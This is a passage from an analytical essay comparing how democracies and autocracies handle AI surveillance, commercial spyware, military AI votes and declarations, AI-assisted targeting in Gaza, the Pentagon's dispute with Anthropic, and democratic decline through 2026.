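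Feldstein thinks autocratic governments are more likely to fail these tests. He cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia intercept their opponents' messages and track their phones, which Huawei denied. He attributes the difference mainly to the quality of governance, by which he means a country's human rights record, rule of law and independent institutions. These are closer to the liberal component of V-Dem's index than to competitive elections. But his 2022 paper also finds worrying surveillance practices in Singapore, which scores well on that component, as well as in India and Nigeria.

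Feldstein also reports a strong link between restrictions on political liberties and later abuse of surveillance technology. Part of that link may be true by definition, because a government that spies on its critics is already restricting their liberties.

Democracies often reserve their most intrusive systems for people who can't vote. The Israeli army uses facial recognition to monitor Palestinians, and on the US border with Mexico, towers built by an Israeli contractor can spot a person 7.5 miles away. Selectorate theory would predict this, since neither Palestinians in the occupied territories nor migrants belong to the winning coalition. The theory explains India less well. Police there have used facial recognition in sweeps of poor neighbourhoods with many Muslims and migrants from other parts of the country, most of whom can vote, although a government can win without their support.

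Many buyers of surveillance technology get little for their money. Lahore, in Pakistan, installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, but total crime in the surrounding province stayed level or rose over the next few years. People Feldstein interviewed in the Philippines described their government's Chinese equipment as "security theater". An incompetent autocracy may therefore own the technology without becoming better at repression.

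### What Chinese police got from facial recognition

The best evidence that AI surveillance can work as a tool of repression comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) linked three sets of records: 9,267 protests, demands and threats in news reports from 2014 to 2020, nearly three million government contracts, and the software that 7,837 facial recognition companies had registered. They tested whether unrest made local police buy more AI, and whether the AI reduced later unrest.

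When unrest in a Chinese prefecture (an administrative area usually centred on a city) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else, such as rapid growth, might cause both, so Beraja and colleagues isolated the part of the unrest that local weather could explain. A thunderstorm can keep people at home on a day when others are protesting elsewhere in the country, but it gives the police no direct reason to buy software months later. This method produced a larger estimate, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

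Measuring whether the purchases worked is harder because police buy most where they expect trouble, so the researchers again used the weather. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, weather that was one standard deviation more favourable to protest raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation higher, the same weather raised unrest by about 0.69, a quarter less. The reduction was at least half where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone made no detectable difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, also made no detectable difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect modern or well-run local government.

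Unlike the weather, the purchases are not random, so prefectures with more police AI may differ in other ways that the tests missed. Beraja and colleagues also don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI. Still, this evidence is much stronger than what exists for most countries, where researchers know little beyond the fact that the government bought cameras.

The police contracts also helped the companies. In the two years after a company's first contract with police in an area of recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. Many were for commercial customers. Its chance of starting to export roughly tripled.

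Access to data explains some of this. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) compared companies whose police contracts were in areas with many surveillance cameras with companies whose contracts were in areas with few. Both groups had government money and connections, but the first could train its software on far more video of faces. Over three years, companies in the first group released about two more commercial products each than companies in the second. A count of products doesn't measure their quality, but the first group did benefit from the data as well as the money.

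Regime type therefore affects which technology a country builds. A ruling party that fears protests has more reason to buy surveillance tools than a government facing competitive elections, and its purchases make the companies that sell them more competitive abroad. Democracies can create the same advantage in other fields, as American military research did with the internet. A democracy that gave companies footage from a large police camera network would also subsidise better surveillance, whatever its intentions.

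### Who sells to whom

Feldstein's 2019 index found Chinese surveillance technology in 63 countries and American technology in 32. Huawei alone supplied at least 50 countries. The largest non-Chinese supplier was Japan's NEC, with 14, followed by the American companies IBM, with 11, and Palantir, with 9. These counts don't show whether a supplier favoured autocratic buyers.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) examined that question in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, using a database of 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. Their count isn't independent of Feldstein's because they started from his sources, but they also searched the websites and press coverage of many more companies. They used Polity, an older index of democracy, to sort buyers into mature democracies and a second group that combines weak democracies with autocracies. The table shows the average number of deals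 per buying country among the world's 100 largest economies.

| Seller | Deals per mature democracy | Deals per weak democracy or autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more than twice as much surveillance AI as autocracies and weak democracies, largely because they have bigger economies. After adjustment for the size of the trading countries' economies and the distance between them, the two groups were about equally likely to import surveillance AI from a given country. Beraja and colleagues describe autocracies and weak democracies as "more likely to import surveillance AI", but this is true only relative to their purchases of other advanced technology, such as robots, which they buy less often than mature democracies do.

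After the same adjustments, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to have sold surveillance AI to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a mature democracy. This estimate is imprecise, and the margin of error puts the gap anywhere from about 2 to 42 points. The researchers found no such pattern in American sales, or in China's sales of any other advanced technology. Chinese foreign aid didn't explain the pattern.

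In the table, the United States made three times as many deals with the average mature democracy as with the average country in the other group, while China's deals were split much more evenly. The American pattern disappears after adjusting for the size of the buyer's economy, so American companies may sell more to democracies because democracies tend to have larger economies. The adjusted figures show no sign that American companies avoid autocracies with large economies.

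Only 3 of the 23 American companies in the database of deals had announced limits on selling this technology. IBM ruled out some buyers based on regime type, Microsoft ruled out police departments and Google ruled out all governments. American companies may also publicise awkward sales less than Chinese ones do. The results barely changed when Beraja and colleagues left American exports out of their comparisons between China and the rest of the world.

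The timing of purchases is more worrying than the totals. In weak democracies and autocracies, a one standard deviation rise in unrest was associated with a 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of importing Chinese surveillance AI in the same year. There was no such pattern in mature democracies or in imports from the United States. These weak democracies and autocracies also bought more Chinese weapons in years of unrest, which makes it less plausible that they wanted the cameras mainly for traffic management.

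The quality of elections declined more in the weak democracies and autocracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. Beraja and colleagues suggest that rulers who were tightening control both bought the technology and weakened elections, and they don't think the imports caused the decline. Purchases from the United States during unrest were associated with a similar decline, though the estimate is less certain. Of 21 countries that imported an above-median amount from China during unrest, only one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. These numbers are too small to prove much, but they fit what the same researchers found inside China.

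Companies from democracies have often sold surveillance technology to the same repressive governments as Chinese companies. Feldstein reports that in Saudi Arabia, Huawei had a contract for safe cities, Britain's BAE supplied mass surveillance systems and NEC supplied facial recognition cameras. Pakistan's government paid the Canadian company Sandvine $18.5 million for a system to monitor internet traffic. European and American companies also sold AI surveillance tools to China, and some of those tools reached an organisation in Xinjiang. Democracies buy from China too. Marseille, for example, bought its cameras from the Chinese company ZTE.

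Selectorate theory predicted that democracies would limit surveillance at home but still sell surveillance technology abroad, and the prediction about sales holds up well. Chinese and democratic sellers differ in degree, and the difference is clearest when a government faces protests.

### Commercial spyware

Trade data show who bought surveillance technology, but seldom whom the buyers watched. There is better evidence of whom commercial spyware targets, because laboratories can find traces of it on victims' phones. Spyware relies mainly on hacking rather than AI, but private companies sell it to governments much as they sell other surveillance technology. Once installed, it can copy messages and documents and switch on the phone's camera and microphone.

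The best-known spyware comes from companies with Israeli roots. NSO Group makes Pegasus and Paragon makes Graphite. Tal Dilian, a former commander in Israeli military intelligence, founded Intellexa, which sold Predator from bases in Europe. Israel's defence ministry, part of an elected government, licenses exports by companies based in Israel. It allowed sales of Pegasus to Gulf monarchies, some of which used it on dissidents.

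Several elected governments in Europe have also used spyware, or face strong suspicion that they did.

| Country | Targets | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | Opposition politicians, including an election campaign manager in 2019 (Pegasus) | A new government disclosed in 2024 that the authorities had targeted 578 people over six years |
| Spain | Catalan independence leaders (Pegasus) | The government dismissed its intelligence chief in 2022 |
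| Italy | Activists who help migrants at sea (Graphite) | A parliamentary committee confirmed the surveillance in 2025 but judged it lawful |
| Greece | Journalists and an opposition leader (Predator), though the government denies using it | Two senior officials resigned in 2022, and a court convicted four executives in 2026 |

These cases suggest that elected governments also use surveillance on their own voters. In Poland and Greece the targets included politicians who could replace the government, an abuse people usually expect from autocracies. V-Dem recorded a decline in democracy in both countries during those years, so the cases are also some evidence that governments behave worse as democracy weakens.

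In Greece, the journalist Thanasis Koukakis waited almost five years for a court to recognise that someone had spied on him with Predator, according to *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026). In February 2026 the court convicted Dilian and three others linked to Intellexa, who face up to eight years in prison. All four were on the seller's side, and in 2024 a prosecutor had cleared the state agencies of any involvement. Voters didn't punish the government much either, since it won re-election in 2023, less than a year after the two officials resigned.

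Poland did better because the party that had bought Pegasus lost power after the 2023 election, and its successors had both the documents and a political reason to publish them. Parliament opened an inquiry, and prosecutors accused a former justice minister of misusing a fund for crime victims to pay for the spyware. The motive may have been partisan, but the public still learned the scale of the surveillance. Such disclosure seems unlikely in a closed autocracy without a coup or a revolution.

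Elsewhere, governments have often kept their records closed. *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite* (Paganini, 2026) describes European spyware victims who face years of legal battles while governments cite national security. In 2023 the European Parliament called for stronger safeguards, free technical help and a fund for victims' legal costs. Rijtano found that nobody had carried out these recommendations three years later.

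### Can victims abroad get justice?

Foreign victims have had mixed results in democratic courts. Pegasus attacked the phones of staff at El Faro, a Salvadoran news outlet, at least 226 times between June 2020 and November 2021, often shortly before the outlet published a major investigation. The journalists sued its maker, NSO, in California and asked the court to make the company name its client. A judge dismissed the case in September 2026 because the journalists had not shown that it belonged in a California court (Smalley, 2026, *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus*). The case could still return, but almost four years after suing, the journalists have no official answer about who attacked them.

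The UK Supreme Court ruled that Bahrain couldn't claim immunity from a lawsuit by Bahraini exiles over spyware, according to Pundyk (2026) in *U.K. Supreme Court Opens Door for Spyware Victims to Sue Foreign States*. The court could rule this way because the surveillance had harmed the exiles in Britain. The ruling helps exiles in Britain more than it helps dissidents still in Bahrain.

WhatsApp, a large American company, has had more success than either group. It sued NSO in 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 of its users and won. In October 2025 a judge barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp users but cut the punitive damages from $167 million to about $4 million (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). In June 2026 WhatsApp accused NSO of breaking the order. That October the same judge found the evidence too thin, partly because WhatsApp had chosen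 not to reveal much of it (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). A victim without WhatsApp's engineers would find it even harder to prove a new attack.

Governments have also tightened the rules on sales, though unevenly. The EU revised its export law in 2021 so that companies may need permission to sell surveillance tools abroad. Greece nevertheless licensed Intellexa to sell Predator to Madagascar. Israel reportedly cut the number of countries its companies could sell to from 102 to 37 after journalists revealed how customers had used Pegasus. The United States put NSO on a trade blacklist in 2021, and in 2023 President Biden restricted federal agencies' use of commercial spyware. But in 2025 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement revived a contract with Paragon that the Biden administration had suspended. *Tackling Spyware Abuse* (Amirfar, 2026)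 argues that binding and enforceable international rules are still needed.

Most of this scrutiny began in democracies, even when the abuse took place elsewhere. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, identified many of the victims, and newspapers in several democracies jointly investigated NSO's customers. So a researcher in Canada can do more for a Bahraini dissident than any institution in Bahrain can. Canada's free universities and press make this possible without the government having to plan it.

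### Correcting the use of AI

Democratic courts have limited AI surveillance as well as spyware. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled that police in South Wales had used live facial recognition unlawfully, because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. The force changed its rules and later resumed using the technology. In Baltimore, police secretly filmed the city from a plane in 2016. After journalists exposed this, the city openly tested a similar system in 2020. A federal appeals court found that system unconstitutional in 2021, after the test had ended.

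Chinese courts sometimes protect people from facial recognition too, but mainly from companies. In 2020 a court in Hangzhou ordered a wildlife park to delete a visitor's facial data. Chinese courts have not restrained the police in Xinjiang, whose methods became widely known through leaked documents and foreign researchers. The two systems therefore differ most when the government itself conducts the surveillance.

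AI may make this democratic advantage harder to use. Experts could examine Koukakis's phone, but someone identified by a camera in a crowd has no such evidence and may never know it happened. Language models can also read and sort far more intercepted messages than human analysts could, and the data on trade and adoption end before police could easily buy such models. The EU's AI Act bans most live facial recognition by police in public places, but it exempts national security, which European governments have also cited as their reason for withholding spyware records.

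## Military AI: votes, declarations and use in war

Laws on civilian AI usually leave out the armed forces. The EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI law both exempt national defence and security, and the Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence. These exemptions may have been made in good faith, since armies have secrets to protect and EU members have never given the EU control of their defence.

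The laws of war still apply to military AI. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires member countries to check whether new weapons would be illegal, but governments conduct their own reviews and rarely publish them. A country's civilian AI laws are therefore very weak evidence of how it will fight, and its votes on military AI, the declarations it signs and its conduct in war are better.

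### Three UN resolutions

Since 2023 the UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one, and on the use of AI throughout the armed forces. Most recently, it voted on AI in nuclear command systems, which warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to launch.

| Subject | Year | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
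| Autonomous weapons | 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| AI in the military domain | 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 |
| AI in the military domain | 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| AI in nuclear command | 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 |

A committee votes on each text a few weeks before the full Assembly does. In the latest committee vote, in autumn 2026, 163 states backed the autonomous weapons text, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The campaign group counted 156 a year earlier, in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

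The list of opponents has changed more than the totals. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the second. By December 2025, Burundi, Israel and the United States had joined those three, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against all three texts that month.

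The United States had supported the resolution on military AI in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that American diplomats explained the change by warning of "centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution is much milder than this warning suggests. It urges states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI, and it set up a three-day meeting to exchange views. The autonomous weapons text is similarly modest, and Stop Killer Robots was disappointed that it only encouraged further discussion instead of calling for immediate negotiations.

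Voting for these texts is weak evidence of restraint, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding. A vote against is more informative, since it means a government objects even to a fairly harmless discussion.

### Regime type and military power compared

There is no official list of the leading developers of military AI, but a reasonable one would include the United States, China, Russia, Israel, Turkey, South Korea, India, the UK and France. By V-Dem's classification, five of these nine are democracies and four are autocracies (China, Russia, Turkey and India). The table uses this list to sort the 13 states that voted against the December 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons or abstained from the vote.

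| Group | States in group | Opposed or abstained | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All democracies | 87 | 4 | 5% |
| All autocracies | 92 | 9 | 10% |
| Major developers | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| All other UN members | 184 | 8 | 4% |
| Democracies that are major developers | 5 | 2 (Israel, United States) | 40% |
| Autocracies that are major developers | 4 | 3 (China, Russia, Turkey) | 75% |
| Other democracies | 82 | 2 (Argentina, Poland) | 2% |
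| Other autocracies | 88 | 6 (Belarus, Burundi, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Saudi Arabia) | 7% |

The percentages are approximate because V-Dem rates a few places that have no vote at the UN and leaves out some very small states that have one.

Military power predicts the vote much better than regime type does. Major developers were about 13 times as likely as other states to withhold support, while autocracies were about twice as likely as democracies. The result does not depend much on which states count as major developers. If Australia, Germany, Iran and Ukraine were added, 6 of 13 developers, or 46 per cent, would have withheld support. Regime type still helps a little to predict the vote, because autocracies were more likely than democracies to withhold support both among major developers and among other states.

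Alliances with the United States explain very little of this vote. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea neither opposed the resolution nor abstained when the United States turned against it. Argentina, whose president, Javier Milei, is close to Donald Trump, supported it in 2024 but abstained in 2025.

The same division was sharper in the vote on nuclear command. The resolution "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, according to NPT Briefing Book's *80th Session of the UN General Assembly* (2026). Nine states voted against it: Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the UK and the United States. Six of them are among the world's nine nuclear-armed states. The no votes came from 6 per cent of democracies and 4 per cent of autocracies, so democracies did slightly worse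 on this vote.

Britain, France and the United States jointly promised in 2022 to keep humans involved in every decision critical to using nuclear weapons, so the votes don't by themselves show that the six want machines to launch missiles. The three gave a joint explanation of their vote in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). They were willing to state the principle themselves but not to have the Assembly demand it of them.

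### Talks on binding rules

The Assembly has left the drafting of any rules to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 members meet in Geneva. They decide by consensus, so one government can block a decision. Canada avoided this problem in the landmine negotiations by moving them outside the convention.

Members of the Geneva talks agreed a text on autonomous weapons in September 2026. The Netherlands chaired the group that produced it, as The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. In November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. Nearly 100 countries had backed talks on a binding ban, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

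After a week of UN talks on autonomous weapons, the members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that campaigners mainly blamed Russia, but also the United States. Britain, France and Germany also resisted being bound, according to BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, a summary of Guardian reporting.

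The positions of those three European democracies show that an Assembly vote can be a poor guide to whether a country will accept obligations. None of them had opposed the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, which anticipated negotiations, but all three held back once the negotiations might have produced obligations. Democracies were also among the strongest supporters of a treaty. All seven countries that proposed negotiations hold competitive elections, which would be unlikely if regime type made no difference. However, the seven coordinate with one another, and none is a major developer of military AI.

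Some autocracies have also pushed for rules. Cuba, Kazakhstan and Venezuela co-sponsored the 2025 resolution with Austria. Like Austria, they had few advanced weapons of this kind to give up.

### Summits and the American declaration

Smaller groups of states have written their own principles for military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. The United States launched a separate political declaration in 2023. Its principles include training the people who use military AI, testing systems thoroughly and being able to switch off those that behave in unintended ways. None of these principles are legally binding.

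| Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| US-led declaration, 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

These endorsements match regime type more closely than the UN votes do. Of the nine major developers, Britain, France, South Korea and the United States endorsed the Seoul text, while China, India and Russia did not. Israel attended the summit in The Hague without signing, but it later joined the American declaration.

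Diplomacy explains part of the difference. Because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the organisers did not invite it to The Hague or Seoul, so its absence was not entirely its own choice. American partners were also more likely to join a declaration that the United States had written. Those that joined included Libya, Morocco and Singapore, which V-Dem classes as autocracies.

At A Coruña, Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands and South Korea signed even though the United States had stopped supporting such texts. This is among the better evidence for the middle-power version of the claim, because Britain, France, Germany and South Korea have large arms industries to protect and still did not follow Washington. But the signatories could interpret the principles for themselves, and nine months later Britain, France and Germany resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons.

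### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

Israel's war in Gaza is the best-documented case of an army using AI to help choose whom and what to bomb. V-Dem classes Israel as a democracy, although in 2023 it moved Israel from its top group, liberal democracies, to electoral democracies. Freedom House rates Israel Free. These ratings exclude the occupied Palestinian territories, most of whose residents cannot vote in Israeli elections.

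The Israeli army has acknowledged using a system called Habsora, or the Gospel, to recommend targets quickly. The main dispute is about another system, Lavender. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* published an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

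The officers said the army had checked a sample of Lavender's results and found about 90 per cent of them correct. If that rate held for the whole list, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Some officers said they had spent around 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. They also said commanders had accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a single junior militant, and that the army often attacked people at home.

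The army denies using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts compare sources of intelligence, and says that analysts must independently verify each target. It also says that commanders assess whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

In both accounts, software helped to process intelligence on targets and people approved the strikes. The accounts differ on how carefully those people checked. Testimony from six anonymous witnesses cannot establish what happened in every unit, but it was detailed and broadly consistent. The army has not released the records that could settle the matter.

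It is also unclear how many deaths would not have happened without AI. *The New York Times* reported in December 2024 that, on the first day of the war, commanders had allowed officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. That rule was a human decision, but faster software made it more destructive by giving the air force more targets to apply it to.

Israeli democracy restrained this conduct very little. Journalists exposed it despite military censorship, but few voters objected to the scale of the bombing. In a Tel Aviv University poll during the first weeks of the war, after Hamas had killed about 1,200 people in Israel, 1.8 per cent of Jewish Israelis thought the army was using too much firepower in Gaza. Selectorate theory would predict this, because Palestinians in Gaza are not part of Israel's winning coalition.

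In September 2025 the American company Microsoft stopped providing some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit. The Guardian, *+972* and its Hebrew-language partner had reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Journalists in two democracies made Microsoft's decision possible, but neither country's government ordered it.

### Turkish and South Korean weapons

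Turkey, an autocracy, and South Korea, a democracy, can be compared because both are middle powers that build and export such weapons. The table includes Israel for reference.

| State | V-Dem group | Freedom House status | December 2025 vote on autonomous weapons | Example of a system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Democracy | Free | Against | Software that recommends targets |
| South Korea | Democracy | Free | Did not oppose or abstain | Sentry guns that detect and track people |
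| Turkey | Autocracy | Not Free | Abstained | Kargu-2, a small attack drone |

A 2021 report by a UN panel of experts on Libya made the Kargu-2 famous. The panel wrote that in 2020 forces allied with Libya's government had hunted down retreating troops with drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, and that the weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen a target by itself or killed anyone, though many news outlets called this the first autonomous killing. The manufacturer, STM, said that an operator always selects the target.

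Turkey's weapons exports are better documented. The panel found that Turkey had broken the UN arms embargo on Libya. Human Rights Watch reported that an Ethiopian drone strike killed at least 57 people at a camp for displaced people in Tigray in January 2022, and it identified the weapon's remains as a Turkish bomb. A person flies that type of drone remotely, so the strike is evidence about which customers Turkey chooses to sell to, not about autonomous weapons.

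South Korea developed sentry guns for its heavily defended border with North Korea. In 2015 a South Korean manufacturer, DoDAAM, told the BBC that the first version of one gun could fire automatically, but that every customer had asked for safeguards. An operator now has to enter a password before the gun can shoot. The customers included the United Arab Emirates, so an autocracy also wanted a human to make the decision. Any army might want this, because an automatic gun could shoot its own soldiers.

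South Korea also takes part in diplomacy more readily than Turkey. It leads the UN resolution on military AI with the Netherlands, and it hosted the Seoul summit. This fits the belief that democratic middle powers are more willing to support shared rules. Giving up a useful weapon would be stronger evidence, but South Korea's armed forces continue to invest heavily in autonomous systems.

Autonomy in weapons also predates the recent argument about AI. In the 1990s Israel began selling the Harpy, a drone that searches an area for enemy radar and dives into any it finds. Buyers included China, India, South Korea and Turkey.

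Reports differ on how common fully autonomous attacks are today. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) describes growing use of autonomous weapons, mainly drones, in wars from Ukraine to Iran. Activists quoted by the Associated Press think armies' use of drones that strike independently has so far been limited to select instances. Some of the disagreement is probably about definitions, since many drones now steer themselves through the last part of an attack after a person has picked the target.

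### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the American government punished an AI company for trying to limit how the armed forces used its models. The case tests whether a democracy's courts and private companies can restrain an elected government that wants fewer limits on military AI.

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that AI suppliers allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic asked for assurances that the government would not use its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were too unreliable to control weapons without a person involved. The Pentagon replied that a private company should not decide what the armed forces could do, and refused any restrictions.

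On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally uses for companies linked to foreign adversaries. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said included similar limits.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals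 court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported that month. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The courts took different views of the government's actions, but their rulings do not legally conflict because each dealt with a separate designation. The California court treated the government's action as punishment for an opinion, while the appeals court largely accepted the government's judgement about security. Courts in many democracies defer to the government on military matters, which makes them a weaker check on military AI than on police cameras.

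The dispute still shows a large difference between the United States and China. Anthropic publicly refused a demand from the head of the armed forces, sued the government, won one of its cases and stayed in business. After Jack Ma criticised financial regulators in October 2020, the Chinese authorities stopped his company Ant Group's record share sale within two weeks, and he largely disappeared from public view for months. A Chinese AI developer that refused an order from the army would have no independent court to protect it.

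But a company, Anthropic, set these limits, and the elected government wanted them removed. Neither case was about whether the armed forces may build autonomous weapons or analyse Americans' data with AI. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon could use another supplier. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and the department can change it without asking Congress.

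The government also had a serious democratic argument. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and a company that can veto one military use could veto another for worse reasons. That argument supports cancelling the contract and buying from another supplier. It is a much weaker defence of the supply-chain designation, which went further by punishing a company for disagreeing, as a warning to others.

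The timing fits the prediction that a state's conduct worsens as its democracy weakens. V-Dem's score for the United States fell sharply in 2025, the year the country began voting against the UN resolutions, and the dispute with Anthropic followed a few months later. But a change of president explains the same events more simply. The Trump administration opposed international rules on AI from the start, and it would probably have voted the same way even if American courts and newspapers had stayed as strong as before.

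### Threat as a rival explanation

Governments that expect to fight have more reason to want autonomous weapons, whatever their regime. Freedom House rates Ukraine Partly Free and Russia Not Free, but both have developed drones that can finish an attack without a radio link to the pilot, because each side jams the other's links.

The threat of invasion also helps explain which countries want a treaty. None of the seven countries that proposed negotiations in Geneva faces a serious risk of invasion, and only one of them, Belgium, belongs to NATO. Poland, which borders Ukraine, Belarus and the Russian region of Kaliningrad, was the only EU member to abstain on autonomous weapons in December 2025. It had also decided that year to leave the landmine treaty.

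Germany shows how much a democracy's policy on armed drones can change without a change of regime. In December 2020 the Social Democrats, then part of the governing coalition, blocked the army from arming its drones. Parliament's budget committee approved the weapons in April 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The invasion was only part of the reason, because a new coalition had already agreed in November 2021 to allow armed drones. German policy has since gone much further. Helsing, a German company founded in 2021, makes attack drones that use AI to find their targets, and in 2025 it announced plans to produce 6,000 of them for Ukraine.

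Security threats explain the UN votes less well. Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Lithuania have also left the landmine treaty because of Russia, but none of them voted against the autonomous weapons resolution or abstained. South Korea faces a nuclear-armed enemy and still promotes international principles. The United States is in much less danger of invasion than any of these countries, yet it opposed all three resolutions. Its government speaks of winning a race for dominance in AI, which suggests ambition more than fear.

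The threat a state faces therefore predicts what it builds and uses better than it predicts how it votes. Even a threatened government can support a resolution that requires very little. Whether a state has advanced military technology predicts its votes better than threat does, because governments that have the technology object even to the first steps towards rules.

Being under threat doesn't excuse everything a government does. Israel had been attacked, but its commanders still chose how many civilian deaths to accept and how much time officers had to check a name. South Korean engineers required a password before the sentry gun could fire, even on one of the world's most dangerous borders. It is hard to test whether regime type affects such choices, because armies in every kind of state keep the records secret. Israeli officers talked to journalists about the Lavender targeting system,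 but Russian or Chinese officers would take a far greater risk by describing a similar system, if their armies have one.

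## Whether good conduct would survive a change of regime or a gain in power

Governments' conduct on surveillance, weapons and AI rules is a guide to the future only under two doubtful assumptions: that today's democracies will stay democratic, and that states will behave the same way if they gain real control over AI.

### Democracies in decline

At the end of 2025 the world had 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, according to Nord and colleagues. About 74 per cent of people lived in autocracies and only 7 per cent in liberal democracies. V-Dem counted 44 countries becoming less democratic and 18 becoming more so. It counts a country as becoming less democratic when small yearly falls in its electoral score add up to more than 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale. The UK met that test for the first time in the latest report, so at least one of the democracies that Astralis Foundation wants to have a hand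 in shaping AI is already declining by this measure.

V-Dem now classes the United States as an electoral democracy, and the country's liberal democracy score has fallen back to about its 1965 level. In one year the country fell from 20th to 51st in the world, and the score for Congress's power to check the president dropped by a third. A decline of that size took more than four years under Viktor Orbán in Hungary and eight under Aleksandar Vučić in Serbia. V-Dem reassesses the quality of elections only in election years, so the 2025 score still relies on the 2024 vote, which Nord and colleagues consider free and fair.

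The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 will therefore affect the next score. Shortly before the elections, CIVICUS's *USA* (2026) reported that the United States had not invited international observers, that the federal government had run error-prone checks on voters' citizenship, and that armed agents had questioned voters. Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) rated one of eight areas of American democracy as stable, five as under pressure and two as of serious concern.

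The opposition Democrats won both houses of Congress anyway. The political scientist Michael McFaul argues in *Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break* (2026) that these victories ensure any further attempt by President Trump to undermine democratic institutions will fail. That seems too confident, since Trump will command the armed forces and federal agencies for two more years. Kenworthy also welcomes the result in *The 2026 US Midterms* (2026) but warns that the threats have not ended.

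Voters have reversed democratic decline elsewhere too. Orbán lost power in April 2026 after 16 years, and Vučić had to concede an election defeat in October, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Autokratisierung ist umkehrbar* (2026). However, *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) cites a study which found that only about a fifth of democracies that start to decline avoid a breakdown. But V-Dem had classed Hungary as an autocracy for years before Orbán's defeat, so even a breakdown need not be permanent.

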